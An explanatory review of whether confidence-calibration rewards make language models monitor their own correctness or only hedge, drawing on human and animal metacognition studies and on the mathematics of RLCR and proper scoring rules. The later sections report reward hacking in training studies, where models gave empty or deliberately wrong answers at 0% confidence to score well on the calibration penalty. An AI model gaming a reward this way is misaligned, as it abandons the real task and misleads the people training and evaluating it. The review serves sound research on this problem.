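# Does rewarding stated confidence make language models monitor themselves, or only hedge?

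## What self-monitoring means and how it differs from hedging

Metacognition is the ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking. A student uses it when she notices that she hasn't understood a chapter and rereads it. Psychologists have studied metacognition for decades, largely through memory and learning, and since about 2023 a growing number of computer scientists have looked for something like it in large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. This would be useful because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A model that could tell them apart could warn its user, look something up or decline to answer.

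Developers can try to train that ability. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) bases part of the reward on stated confidence, which is a probability or rating that a model writes about its own answer. Its method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), rewards a correct answer and subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome.

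Suppose a model with this training gets a hard history question. It reasons for a while, writes an answer, briefly analyzes its doubts and then states a confidence of 40%. The model has given an answer that it rated more likely wrong than right, and the output format gave it no way to withhold the answer. The training may have taught it to monitor itself, or only to attach suitable numbers to answers it would have given anyway.

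That 40% could be accurate, meaning that about 40% of the answers marked 40% are right. It could also draw on the model's own state, meaning whatever inside the model made this particular answer more or less secure. And the model's behaviour could depend on the number, or on the signal behind it, for instance in whether the model answers at all. Evidence for any one of these claims doesn't settle the other two.

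Hedging is wording that signals doubt, such as "I think" or "possibly", whether or not the model is internally uncertain. A model can learn to sound cautious from its training, and stating a low confidence percentage can be part of that habit.

### Two levels, with information flowing both ways

The terms for distinguishing these possibilities come from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, such as searching memory for the capital of Finland, while the meta level keeps a continually updated model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta level starts, continues or stops an action.

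Monitoring and control work together in a memory search. Before any answer comes to mind, a quick feeling of knowing determines whether the person searches at all. If the search finds nothing, they try again only while that feeling stays strong enough and the effort seems worthwhile. When they find a possible answer, they give it only if their confidence in it meets a threshold.

Nelson and Narens call monitoring and control "logically (even if not always psychologically) independent", meaning that either can exist without the other. They describe a "spylike" mechanism that monitors without control, since it has information about a system but no power over it. Control can also exist without monitoring, as in a heater on a timer that comes on at six whether or not the house is cold.

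Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, looked for such separations in 20 language models by asking, after each answer, whether the model would keep or withdraw it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on five sets of tasks, although every answer was right on four of them. Five other models kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli calls their behaviour consistent with monitoring without control, but the keep rate alone can't establish this, because a model with no monitoring would also keep everything. Showing that a model monitors itself but doesn't act on it requires separate evidence of the monitoring. Cacioli also acknowledges that a keep-or-withdraw choice may measure response style as much as monitoring.

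Nelson and Narens treated introspective reports as data to be explained, much as someone who studies optics examines a telescope for distortions instead of trusting the view through it. Their own early experiments gave them reason to distrust such reports. After studying a list of number-word pairs once, people gave highly consistent judgements about which items they would later recognise, but those judgements barely predicted which ones they did recognise. Likewise, if a language model gives the same confidence whenever it meets the same question, that shows only that its reports are repeatable.

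The framework fits language models imperfectly. A person's meta level may be hard to locate in the brain, but a standard language model is not designed with a separate component for it. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that models may not form a second-order evaluation of their own processing unless prompted to. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no agreed definition of metacognition, and found many papers that use the word for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. The stricter usage defines metacognition by which information reaches which process and what then changes. This definition is functional, so showing that a model meets it would not settle whether the model is conscious.

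### Answering everything, then choosing what to volunteer

A witness who says "I don't remember" may have a poor memory, a poor sense of which memories to trust, or a strong fear of being wrong. The reply alone doesn't show which. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) devised an experiment that distinguishes these three causes.

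They gave 71 students a 60-question general-knowledge test twice. On the first pass the students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. On the second pass they could skip questions. Each right answer earned one shekel. Each wrong answer cost about half of the students one shekel and the rest ten.

Koriat and Goldsmith assumed that a person volunteers an answer when their estimate of the probability that it is correct reaches some threshold, and withholds it otherwise. This lets us measure three things separately. We measure monitoring by how well the first-pass ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, and the use of monitoring by how closely the second-pass choices follow those ratings. The threshold is the rating at which the person switches from withholding answers to volunteering them.

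All three were measurable. Among students who had to produce their own answers, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness averaged 0.87, and the one between confidence and volunteering averaged 0.97, so they relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified. The estimated threshold averaged 0.61 under the mild penalty and 0.84 under the heavy one, and a plain threshold rule accounted for 92% of all decisions. These students got 47% of the questions right when forced to answer. When they could skip questions, 76% of the answers they volunteered were right under the mild penalty and 88% under the heavy one, but the share of all questions they answered correctly fell to about 38%.

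In a second experiment, with 30 students, Koriat and Goldsmith impaired monitoring but left control intact by mixing in deceptive questions, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently say is Sydney. On these questions, the students' confidence barely tracked correctness (the correlation was 0.26, against 0.90 for ordinary questions). They still volunteered answers according to their confidence (0.88), with about the same threshold as before, but only 21% of the answers they volunteered were right.

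This procedure can be applied directly to language models. The researcher first requires the model to answer a question and state its confidence, then asks the same question again with the option to withhold an answer and a known penalty for error. RLCR training includes only the first step.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be accurate in two senses. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity or resolution, is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

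The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Steyvers and Peters interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Take two models that each answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
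|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 90% | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| B | 15% | 40 | 6 | 34 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Model A states 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time. Model B is right on 54 of the 60 questions it marks at 90%, and on 6 of the 40 it marks at 15%. But because model A's confidence never varies, every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie, and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 34 = 1,836 of them. Another 528 are ties, which count as half each and add 264. Model B's AUROC is therefore 2,100 / 2,400, or 0.875.

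The difference matters when a model can choose whether to answer. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −2 and a withheld answer 0. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Either model scores 60 − 80 = −20 if it answers everything. Model B can withhold the 40 answers it marked at 15% and score 54 − 12 = +42. Model A marked every answer at 60%, which is below two thirds, so the best it can do with its confidence is withhold everything and score zero.

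A model can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a participant who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This participant separates right from wrong perfectly but is extremely overconfident. Real models show milder versions of this. On a multiple-choice test that Steyvers and Peters describe, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.778 and was still overconfident. Whether the mismatch does harm depends on who uses the numbers. If model B had written 99% and 98% in place of 90% and 15%, a rule with a threshold of two thirds would accept every answer and the score would fall back to −20, while a rule fitted to the model's own record could still recover the +42. For this reason, Koriat and Goldsmith treat discrimination as essential to control. A user reading one percentage on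 a screen has no record to fit, so calibration matters a great deal to them.

A model may have a higher AUROC simply because it is better at the task, because, as Servajean and Servajean point out, skill at a task limits how much information is available for judging one's answers. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the discrimination a model achieves by the most its task performance would allow. A ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence reflects all the available information. On three two-choice tasks, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all scored above 0.5 and below 1. The correction matters for training studies because training that raises accuracy could also raise AUROC without making the model better at using the information available for judging its answers.

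### What confidence training could produce

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence could produce any of four outcomes, or a mixture of them that varies by subject.

**Uniform hedging.** The model learns to sound less sure about every answer. Model A is the pure case. Its calibration is perfect, so a calibration score cannot detect the hedging, but a measure of discrimination such as AUROC can. *Measuring metacognitive performance* notes that AUROC is insensitive to a general preference for higher or lower ratings. So if training lowers all of an overconfident model's numbers together, calibration improves and AUROC stays the same. Harder questions provide a second check, because a model that writes 60% by habit will keep writing it when only 30% of its answers are right.

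**Confidence read from the question** varies, but it follows features that anyone could see, such as the topic or how famous the person in the question is. This makes it much harder to catch. Suppose that 60 of the 100 questions concern history and 40 concern chemistry, and that model B has learned only to write 90% for history and 15% for chemistry. It keeps its perfect calibration, its AUROC of 0.875 and even its +42. The problem shows up only within a subject, where model B's confidence is constant and its AUROC is 0.5.

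Existing models do this to some degree. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared self-rated confidence with the fame of the entity in each question and with whether the model had known the specific fact beforehand. Confidence rose with fame overall, but only in a single step, from about 3 for obscure entities to about 5 for famous ones. Among the obscure entities, fame had no relationship with confidence, while knowing the fact correlated with it at 0.134, or about 2% of the variance. Confidence therefore mostly followed a coarse rule about the subject and carried only a little information about the individual answer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) found something similar in methods that predict when a model will make something up. After it estimated how much of their success came from the question alone,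 the share left for the model's awareness of itself was substantially smaller than earlier work had reported.

**A report from the model's own state that nothing else uses.** To establish this spylike mechanism, a researcher has to show that the report carries information an outsider lacks, which philosophers call privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests whether a model reports on itself better than another model can when both have the same prompt and output. It used reports of sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the reports followed the style of the text instead of the setting. After being asked for a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the true value was, a guess that anyone reading the sentence could have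 made.

The test should not demand more of models than people can manage. Koriat (1993) argued that people infer their feeling of knowing from whatever comes to mind while they search for an answer, rather than reading it directly from an internal monitor. Such cues can mislead. When people reason hurriedly, for example, the ease of their own responses creates an illusion of being correct (*Metacognition*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). The inference still draws on the person's own state, because the cues arise from that person's attempt at the question. A comparable cue in a language model is output consistency, meaning how strongly its answers concentrate on a single option when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. If a model's confidence follows its own consistency across questions that share a topic and are equally hard for other models, the topic cannot explain that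 pattern.

Even then, the model's stated confidence may not affect what it does. This would show if a model could withhold an answer, faced a penalty that made withholding worthwhile, and still answered as readily when it reported 20% confidence as when it reported 90%. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes models like this. Its software prompts the model for a feeling of knowing before each problem, then uses decision boundaries fitted to that model to manage its reasoning attempts. Damani and colleagues likewise used stated confidence to choose among several answers to one question. Both methods can be useful, but in both the control comes from the surrounding program.

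If the signal behind a model's stated confidence also guides its behaviour, the model should withhold answers, check or search more often when its confidence is low. That correlation is necessary but far from proof, since model B, which can only tell history questions from chemistry questions, would show it too. Stronger evidence comes from interventions such as activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to a model's internal activations and watch whether its behaviour changes. If steering a confidence signal changes both the stated number and the rate of abstention (declining to answer, or saying "I don't know"), the two probably share a source. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence signals do guide abstention, and describes externally observable confidence as a noisy and partial readout of richer internal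 states. If so, a model could use its confidence signal well even if the percentage it writes reflects that signal poorly.

Editing the percentage itself tests something different, whether the model responds to written text as it might to a note from the user. A researcher could replace "40%" with "90%" in the model's text and see whether its next action changes. Changing the payoffs provides another check, borrowed from Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments with students. A heavier penalty for errors should raise the minimum confidence at which a model is willing to answer, without changing its confidence in each answer. If the stated numbers also fall, the model may be treating the penalty as a cue to sound more careful.

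## How the same question was tested in animals and people

Animals can't write a percentage, so psychologists have to infer self-monitoring from what animals do to earn food. The problem of hedging appears here in a simple form, because an animal that presses an "uncertain" key at the right moments may be monitoring itself, or it may have learned to press the key in response to particular sights and sounds.

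J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such study in 1995. It tested a single bottlenosed dolphin, which heard a tone and pressed one paddle if the pitch was 2,100 Hz and another if it was anything lower, down to 1,200 Hz. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin used the third paddle most for tones 14 Hz below 2,100 Hz, about an eighth of a semitone. Smith, Beran and colleagues report in *Animal Metacognition* (2009) that on easy trials the dolphin swam at the paddles so fast that its bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics, but on hard ones it hesitated and wavered.

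Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, gives three ways the dolphin could have produced this result without introspection. It may have learned that tones in a narrow band of pitches rarely led to a reward. It may have used its own wavering as a cue. Or neither main paddle may have attracted it strongly on hard trials, so it pressed the third by default, which Hampton calls response competition.

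Hampton separates public information, which an onlooker could use equally well, from private information, which only the subject has. Suppose a friend asks a psychologist whether she can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. She will probably say yes, but the friend could have predicted that from her job. Judging whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book requires privileged access, because she has to search her own memory.

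### Choosing before the test appears

Hampton had tried to rule out the public explanations in an earlier experiment, *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001). A monkey saw a picture on a touch screen and waited through a delay, which Hampton had lengthened until the monkey's accuracy was between chance and perfect. Before the test appeared, the monkey could usually choose whether to take it, but on some trials it had to. If it picked the picture it had seen, it got a favourite food, and if it picked a wrong one, it got nothing. If it declined the test, it always got a less attractive food.

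The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on forced trials, where they could not decline, so they were declining the tests they would have done worse on. They also declined more often after longer delays. On some trials Hampton showed no picture, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they overwhelmingly declined the test.

The monkeys chose whether to take the test before they saw the answers, so they couldn't react to their own wavering over them. They also never had to choose between declining and a particular answer. The pictures were new every day, so learning which ones were hard didn't help. Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely remaining explanation. The monkeys might instead have sensed from their posture or arousal whether they had been paying attention, but this would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture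 triggered the attentive state.

Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, writes that the field came to regard this design as the gold standard. Crystal and Foote adapted it for rats in 2007. The rats heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and judged whether it was short or long. They earned six pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong one, and three for declining the test. As the durations approached the middle of the range, the rats declined more often, and their accuracy fell further on tests they could not decline than on tests they chose to take.

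These payoffs make declining hard to interpret. A rat that guessed between the two levers got six pellets half the time, or three on average, the same as it got for declining. Declining therefore gained it nothing on average, even on a hopeless test. The rat may have declined because it preferred a guaranteed reward, although it still had to distinguish hard trials from easy ones somehow.

### How reinforcement alone produces the opt-out curve

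The most damaging reply used a model that Smith and other colleagues had themselves published in 2008. Crystal credits that article with ending the belief that results like these required metacognition. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) shows how such a model works, using about 3,000 trials from a macaque named Murph.

Murph saw boxes of randomly placed white dots at 60 levels of density. "Sparse" was the right response for the lower 30 levels and "dense" for the upper 30. Right answers earned food and wrong ones a timeout. A third response simply brought up the next trial, and Murph used it mostly near the boundary. The model reproduces this in four steps:

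1. The monkey perceives density with some error, so level 10 may look like anything from 8 to 12.
2. Past rewards and errors give the "sparse" and "dense" responses a strength at each apparent density. Errors are common near the boundary, so each strength falls off exponentially from its own end of the scale towards the middle.
3. Declining always has the same consequence, so it has the same low strength at every density.
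4. On each trial the monkey makes whichever response is strongest.

At either end of the density scale, the "sparse" or "dense" response is by far the strongest. Near the middle, both are weaker than the response to decline, whose strength is constant, so the monkey declines. It can do this without assessing whether it knows the answer.

The perceptual errors in step 1 also explain why the simulated monkey does better on tests it chooses to take than on those it is forced to take. Suppose a box at level 29, which is sparse, looks like level 27 on one trial and level 31 on another. The monkey may correctly answer "sparse" when it sees 27 and decline when it sees 31. If it couldn't decline, it would answer "dense" at 31 and be wrong.

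For Hampton's task, the model uses the strength of a fading memory instead of density. Suppose the memory starts at 1 and halves every 20 seconds, while declining always has a strength of 0.3. The monkey takes the test after 20 seconds, when the memory is at 0.5, but declines after 40 seconds, when it is at 0.25. It also declines when there was no picture, because it has no memory of one. If some memories fade more slowly than others, the monkey will take the 40-second test only when its memory has lasted unusually well, so it will be more accurate on the tests it chooses to take.

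Le Pelley made a similar case in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* (2012), using a simple model of reinforcement learning. Crystal reports that Le Pelley's models reproduce the main results from Hampton's monkeys and the rats. Crystal thinks researchers should credit an animal with metacognition only when memory, learning and its other abilities can't produce the result on their own.

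But fitting the curve doesn't show that the animal works like the associative model. In 2015 Smith and colleagues also fitted Murph's data with a model in which the monkey monitors its uncertainty and declines whenever the apparent density falls between two boundaries. The best-fitting boundaries were at levels 27.1 and 34.2. This model's predictions differed from the observed proportions by 0.014 on average, compared with 0.019 for the associative model. When they fitted the monitoring model to the associative model's own predictions, the average difference was only 0.0013. The two models are practically the same mathematically, so an opt-out curve can't show which one describes the animal.

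The associative account weakens the density task as evidence of monitoring more than it weakens the memory task. The model of Murph's performance on the density task compares the appearance of a picture, which any onlooker can see, whereas the model of Hampton's task compares the strength of the monkey's own memory. On Nelson and Narens's functional definition, a system that uses the strength of a memory to decide whether to take a test already has a simple kind of monitoring and control. The model doesn't require anything further, such as the monkey being aware that it remembers.

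### Experiments designed to exclude the associative account

Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006), in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*, delayed the feedback. Monkeys judged whether boxes were sparse or dense and learned their results only at the end of each block of trials, with all the rewards first and then all the timeouts. They therefore couldn't connect a reward with the box that had earned it. One of the two monkeys still declined trials adaptively, as did human participants.

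That monkey's choices didn't follow its rewards. It declined trials at two levels of density equally often, even though it was right on 95% of the trials it attempted at one level and 24% at the other. If it had been going by past rewards, it should have declined far more often at the 24% level. Smith and colleagues conclude that its choices followed its own way of dividing sparse from dense.

Critics point out that the monkey had received immediate feedback on the easiest boxes as it entered each new task, and Crystal argues that the 2008 model covers experiments with delayed feedback. In that model, the strengths can spread from the easy ends of the scale and weaken with distance. Declines then cluster wherever the two strengths balance, even if the monkey has put the boundary in the wrong place. So delayed feedback rules out the possibility that the monkey remembered which hard pictures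 went unrewarded, but not that it generalized from the easy ones.

In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues combined delayed feedback with transfer between tasks, and monkeys still declined the hardest trials. Le Pelley's model also reproduced the key findings of that experiment.

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, had monkeys bet on each answer after giving it. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes the memory version, in which a monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. The monkey then chose between an icon that gave a large reward only if the answer was right and one that gave a small reward either way. The monkeys had learned to bet on perceptual tasks, and they bet sensibly on the memory task immediately, which rules out a learned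 habit tied to particular pictures. Because they bet after answering, response competition is also ruled out.

The monkeys' bets on the new task could still reflect a habit based on speed. Hampton points out that slow answers went with both errors and small bets. Slow answers tend to be wrong in any task, so a monkey that had learned to bet little after a slow answer would do the same in the new task. In a further experiment, the monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. This is a useful form of control, but the requests alone don't show what prompted them.

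Opinion has moved towards accepting metacognition in monkeys. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Hampton (2019) likewise judges that some of this behaviour appears to rest on introspection. Crystal had earlier warned that asserting a consensus wouldn't resolve the dispute. Some of the better evidence now comes from brain studies and is of a kind that opt-out curves can't provide. Subias and colleagues cite studies in which impairing a monkey's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dissociated its judgements about its memory or perception from the memory or perception itself.

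Philosophers still object that a monkey may decline a hard trial because it feels anxious, without representing its own ignorance. Being uncertain is different from knowing that one is uncertain, and behaviour alone may never show whether an animal knows.

### What training did to people's confidence

People can rate their confidence directly, so researchers can reward accurate ratings and see what changes. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (2019), Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues did this over eight sessions of a perceptual task. They gave 29 people feedback on their confidence ratings and 32 others feedback only on their answers.

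The group that received feedback on its confidence improved its Brier score relative to the other group. This score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The improvement carried over to new images and to a memory task. But a Brier score can improve without any gain in discrimination. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores about 0.23. If they learn to always state 75%, their score improves to about 0.19, even though they still give right and wrong answers the same confidence.

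Carpenter and colleagues modelled the overall level of confidence ratings separately from metacognitive efficiency, which is how well the ratings distinguished correct from incorrect answers, corrected for task performance. They found that the ratings shifted and that efficiency increased. Early shifts in confidence statistically predicted the later gains in efficiency.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, doubted that the training had caused the gain. The first session, which served as the baseline, had no rewards, so participants may have tried harder once rewards began. The instructions for the confidence scale also conflicted with how the experimenters scored it, and participants could have adjusted to the scoring without monitoring themselves any better. When Rouy and colleagues fixed both problems in a preregistered replication, they found moderate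 evidence that training had no effect on metacognitive performance.

Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, ran two experiments with 518 people in total and gave about half of them feedback after every trial. Feedback improved their calibration, but even after seven days it had not changed their perceptual sensitivity or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The feedback was about people's answers, not their confidence ratings, so this is a less direct test of rewarding confidence. Still, in these three studies people learned how high their ratings should be more reliably than they learned which answers to doubt.

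### What a good test has to vary

The obvious way to check whether an animal relies on learned cues is to see whether its behavior transfers to a new task. Hampton suggested giving the dolphin a new range of tones, with a target of 3,100 Hz, to see whether it immediately declined those just below the target. If it had learned only to avoid certain pitches, it would have to learn again which tones to decline. The new task should also disrupt cues that might survive a change of stimulus, such as the speed of an answer.

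An animal that monitors itself should also show more doubt on harder trials when nothing in the stimulus marks them as harder. Smith and colleagues tested this in 1998 by showing monkeys four shapes in a row and then asking whether a single shape had been among them. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items best. The experimenters had assigned 101 shapes to the four positions at random, so the test shape's appearance did not indicate how well the monkey would remember it. The monkeys still declined to answer more often when the shape came from the middle of the list. One of them, Baker, also declined most often when the shape had not been on the list, although its accuracy on those trials was high. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow to answer on those trials, since it may have been responding to its own delay.

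Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the Witness Stand*, complained that animal research hadn't done enough to distinguish monitoring from control. Changing the payoffs, as they had done with students, would help with animals too, since it should move the point at which an animal declines a trial but not its ability to tell good trials from bad. The incentives also have to be in place during the baseline, or the experimenter may mistake extra effort for learning.

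Some experiments with apes come close to testing this question. Apes look into opaque tubes for hidden food more often when they haven't seen where the experimenter put it. Subias and colleagues report that when looking took more effort, apes cut back sharply on unnecessary looks but kept making necessary ones. A simple habit of searching until food appears would not produce that difference. When the food was more attractive, apes looked more often even after seeing where it went. Response competition predicts the opposite, because a better reward should make them grab the right tube sooner. But the extra looks may also just reflect that apes enjoy looking at good food.

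## What a confidence reward pays for

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a model 1 for each attempt whose final answer is right and 0 for each whose final answer is wrong. Under this reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. So a model does best by always guessing, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. It also gains nothing by admitting that it is guessing. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train a small version of Qwen 2.5, with three billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 67%, and its average stated confidence rose from 95% to 99%. The reward didn't depend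 on stated confidence, so it gave the model no incentive to lower that confidence.

Training stated confidence goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans's *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence to imitate. That confidence was the share of questions of the same type that GPT-3 got right. An easy question like 10 × 10 could have a low confidence because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. In effect, this trained GPT-3 to base its confidence on the type of question.

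Lin and colleagues used imitation because it was easier to set up with OpenAI's tools, though they thought it would be more principled to use reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule scores a stated probability so that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Damani and colleagues introduced RLCR, which combines a proper scoring rule with the usual point for a right answer.

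### Why honest confidence earns the most

The RLCR reward for one answer is

reward = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score of that answer. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64.

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. If it is right, it earns 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q². If it is wrong, it earns −q². Weighting the two by their chances gives

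expected reward = p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term contains q, and it is zero when q equals p. Any other stated confidence lowers the average reward by the square of the difference between q and p. If p is 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.27 for stating 90%, and 0.20 for stating 100%.

Squaring the gap between confidence and outcome is essential. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, a model that is right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for stating 60% confidence, but only 0.40 for stating 100%, so it would score better by exaggerating.

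If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, it receives an average reward of p², so answers more likely to be right still receive more. With honest confidence, an answer with a 70% chance of being right receives 0.49 on average, and one with a 40% chance receives 0.16. Damani and colleagues prove that the best confidence to state for any answer is its true chance of being right, and that among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right receives the highest average reward.

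Once a model has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so the "true chance" p that it is right exists only relative to what the model can take into account. If the model's confidence can't reflect any difference between two groups of questions, p is its accuracy across both groups together. Otherwise, each group has its own p.

### What hedging earns

Hedging by the same amount on every answer does not maximize the reward. Models A and B, from the example in the first section, each get 60 of 100 questions right. Model A states 60% every time and earns an average reward of 0.36 per question. Model B averages 0.81 on the 60 answers it marks at 90% and 0.0225 on the 40 it marks at 15%, for an overall average of 0.495. A model with the same accuracy that gave 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one would average 0.60.

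A calibrated model's average reward equals its accuracy squared plus the variance of its confidence. Models A and B both get 0.36 from accuracy. Model B gets another 0.135 from variance because its confidence varies with its chance of being right.

Still, uniform hedging is rewarded much more than overconfidence. A model that is right 60% of the time but always states 95% receives an average reward of about 0.24. If it learns to always state 60%, it gains about 0.12, nearly as much as it would then gain by learning to discriminate as well as model B. To hedge uniformly, it only has to learn a single number, but to discriminate, it needs information about which answers are likely to be wrong. A model that lacks this information, or whose training ends early, could stop at uniform hedging.

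### What the reward leaves open

The reward depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer is right, so Model B gets 0.495 whether it identifies its weaker answers by how inconsistent its own attempts were or only by topic, giving history high confidence and chemistry low. Lin and colleagues raised a related worry about calibration in general, that a model could achieve it by imitating a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

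A model that sets its confidence by topic can still increase its reward, because it ignores differences between questions on the same topic. In this example, it could gain up to another 0.105 per question by working out which of its history answers are wrong and which of its chemistry answers are right. It could do this using an internal signal or a finer feature of the question, such as the number of digits in a multiplication. The reward favours whichever source better separates right answers from wrong ones, and favours neither if they do so equally well.

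The reward also pays nothing for acting on the report. Wu and colleagues make this clear by deriving the same formula from a decision that someone else takes after the model has finished:

1. A rule outside the model shows its answer only if the stated confidence reaches some threshold t.
2. A right answer that the rule shows scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. Withholding an answer scores 2t − 1. With these scores, showing an answer is worthwhile exactly when its chance of being right is above t.
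3. Nobody knows which threshold the user will want, so the reward is the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1.
4. The rule shows an answer with confidence q at every threshold up to q. If the answer is right, this contributes q to the average. The higher thresholds, at which the rule withholds it, contribute q − q². The total is 2q − q².
5. If the answer is wrong, the first part is −q and the second is still q − q², for a total of −q².

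The RLCR rewards for right and wrong answers measure how useful the model's stated confidence would be to a user whose tolerance for error is unknown. But during training, the model never chooses whether to show or withhold its answer, and the reward doesn't depend on anything it does after stating its confidence.

RLCR slightly discourages abstention. If the model writes "I don't know" at 0% confidence, the checker marks it wrong and it earns 0, while a guess with a 15% chance of being right, stated at 15% confidence, earns 0.0225 on average. Developers who want a model to abstain have to reward abstention separately.

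A model could also act on its doubts before it answers, by working longer on a problem that is going badly. Like a right-or-wrong reward, RLCR rewards this extra work only through the better answer it produces, but it rewards it less on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under a right-or-wrong reward but only 0.03 under RLCR, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 under RLCR.

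### When a wrong answer pays better than an honest one

Without the point for correctness, the reward is only the Brier penalty, and the best strategy changes. A model that honestly states 70% confidence earns −(0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) = −0.21 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%, it earns 0, the highest possible reward. Tan and colleagues call it confidence reward hacking when a model answers wrongly, or declines to answer, so that its low confidence will be accurate.

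Damani and colleagues took a model already trained to answer correctly and trained it further with the Brier penalty alone. It learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to 0%. This didn't happen when they applied the training only to the model's written analysis and confidence, and not to its reasoning or answer.

Adding a point for correctness doesn't always remove the incentive to answer wrong on purpose. Log loss, another proper scoring rule, subtracts −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. A model with a 50% chance of being right that honestly states 50% loses about 0.69 either way. The correctness point adds 0.5 on average, so the total is −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at almost 0% confidence scores higher, at almost 0. Honest answering scores higher only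 when the chance of being right is above about 65%.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model was given up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1 with 0% confidence if it was very unsure. When trained with a reward that combined a point for correctness with log loss, it answered −1 almost every time and its accuracy was 0%. When trained with RLCR, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time.

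Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid the problem. They write f(c) for the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. They call a scheme non-hackable if honest confidence always earns the most and a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward. For smooth f and g, a scheme meets the weaker version of this definition, which allows ties, exactly when it satisfies three conditions:

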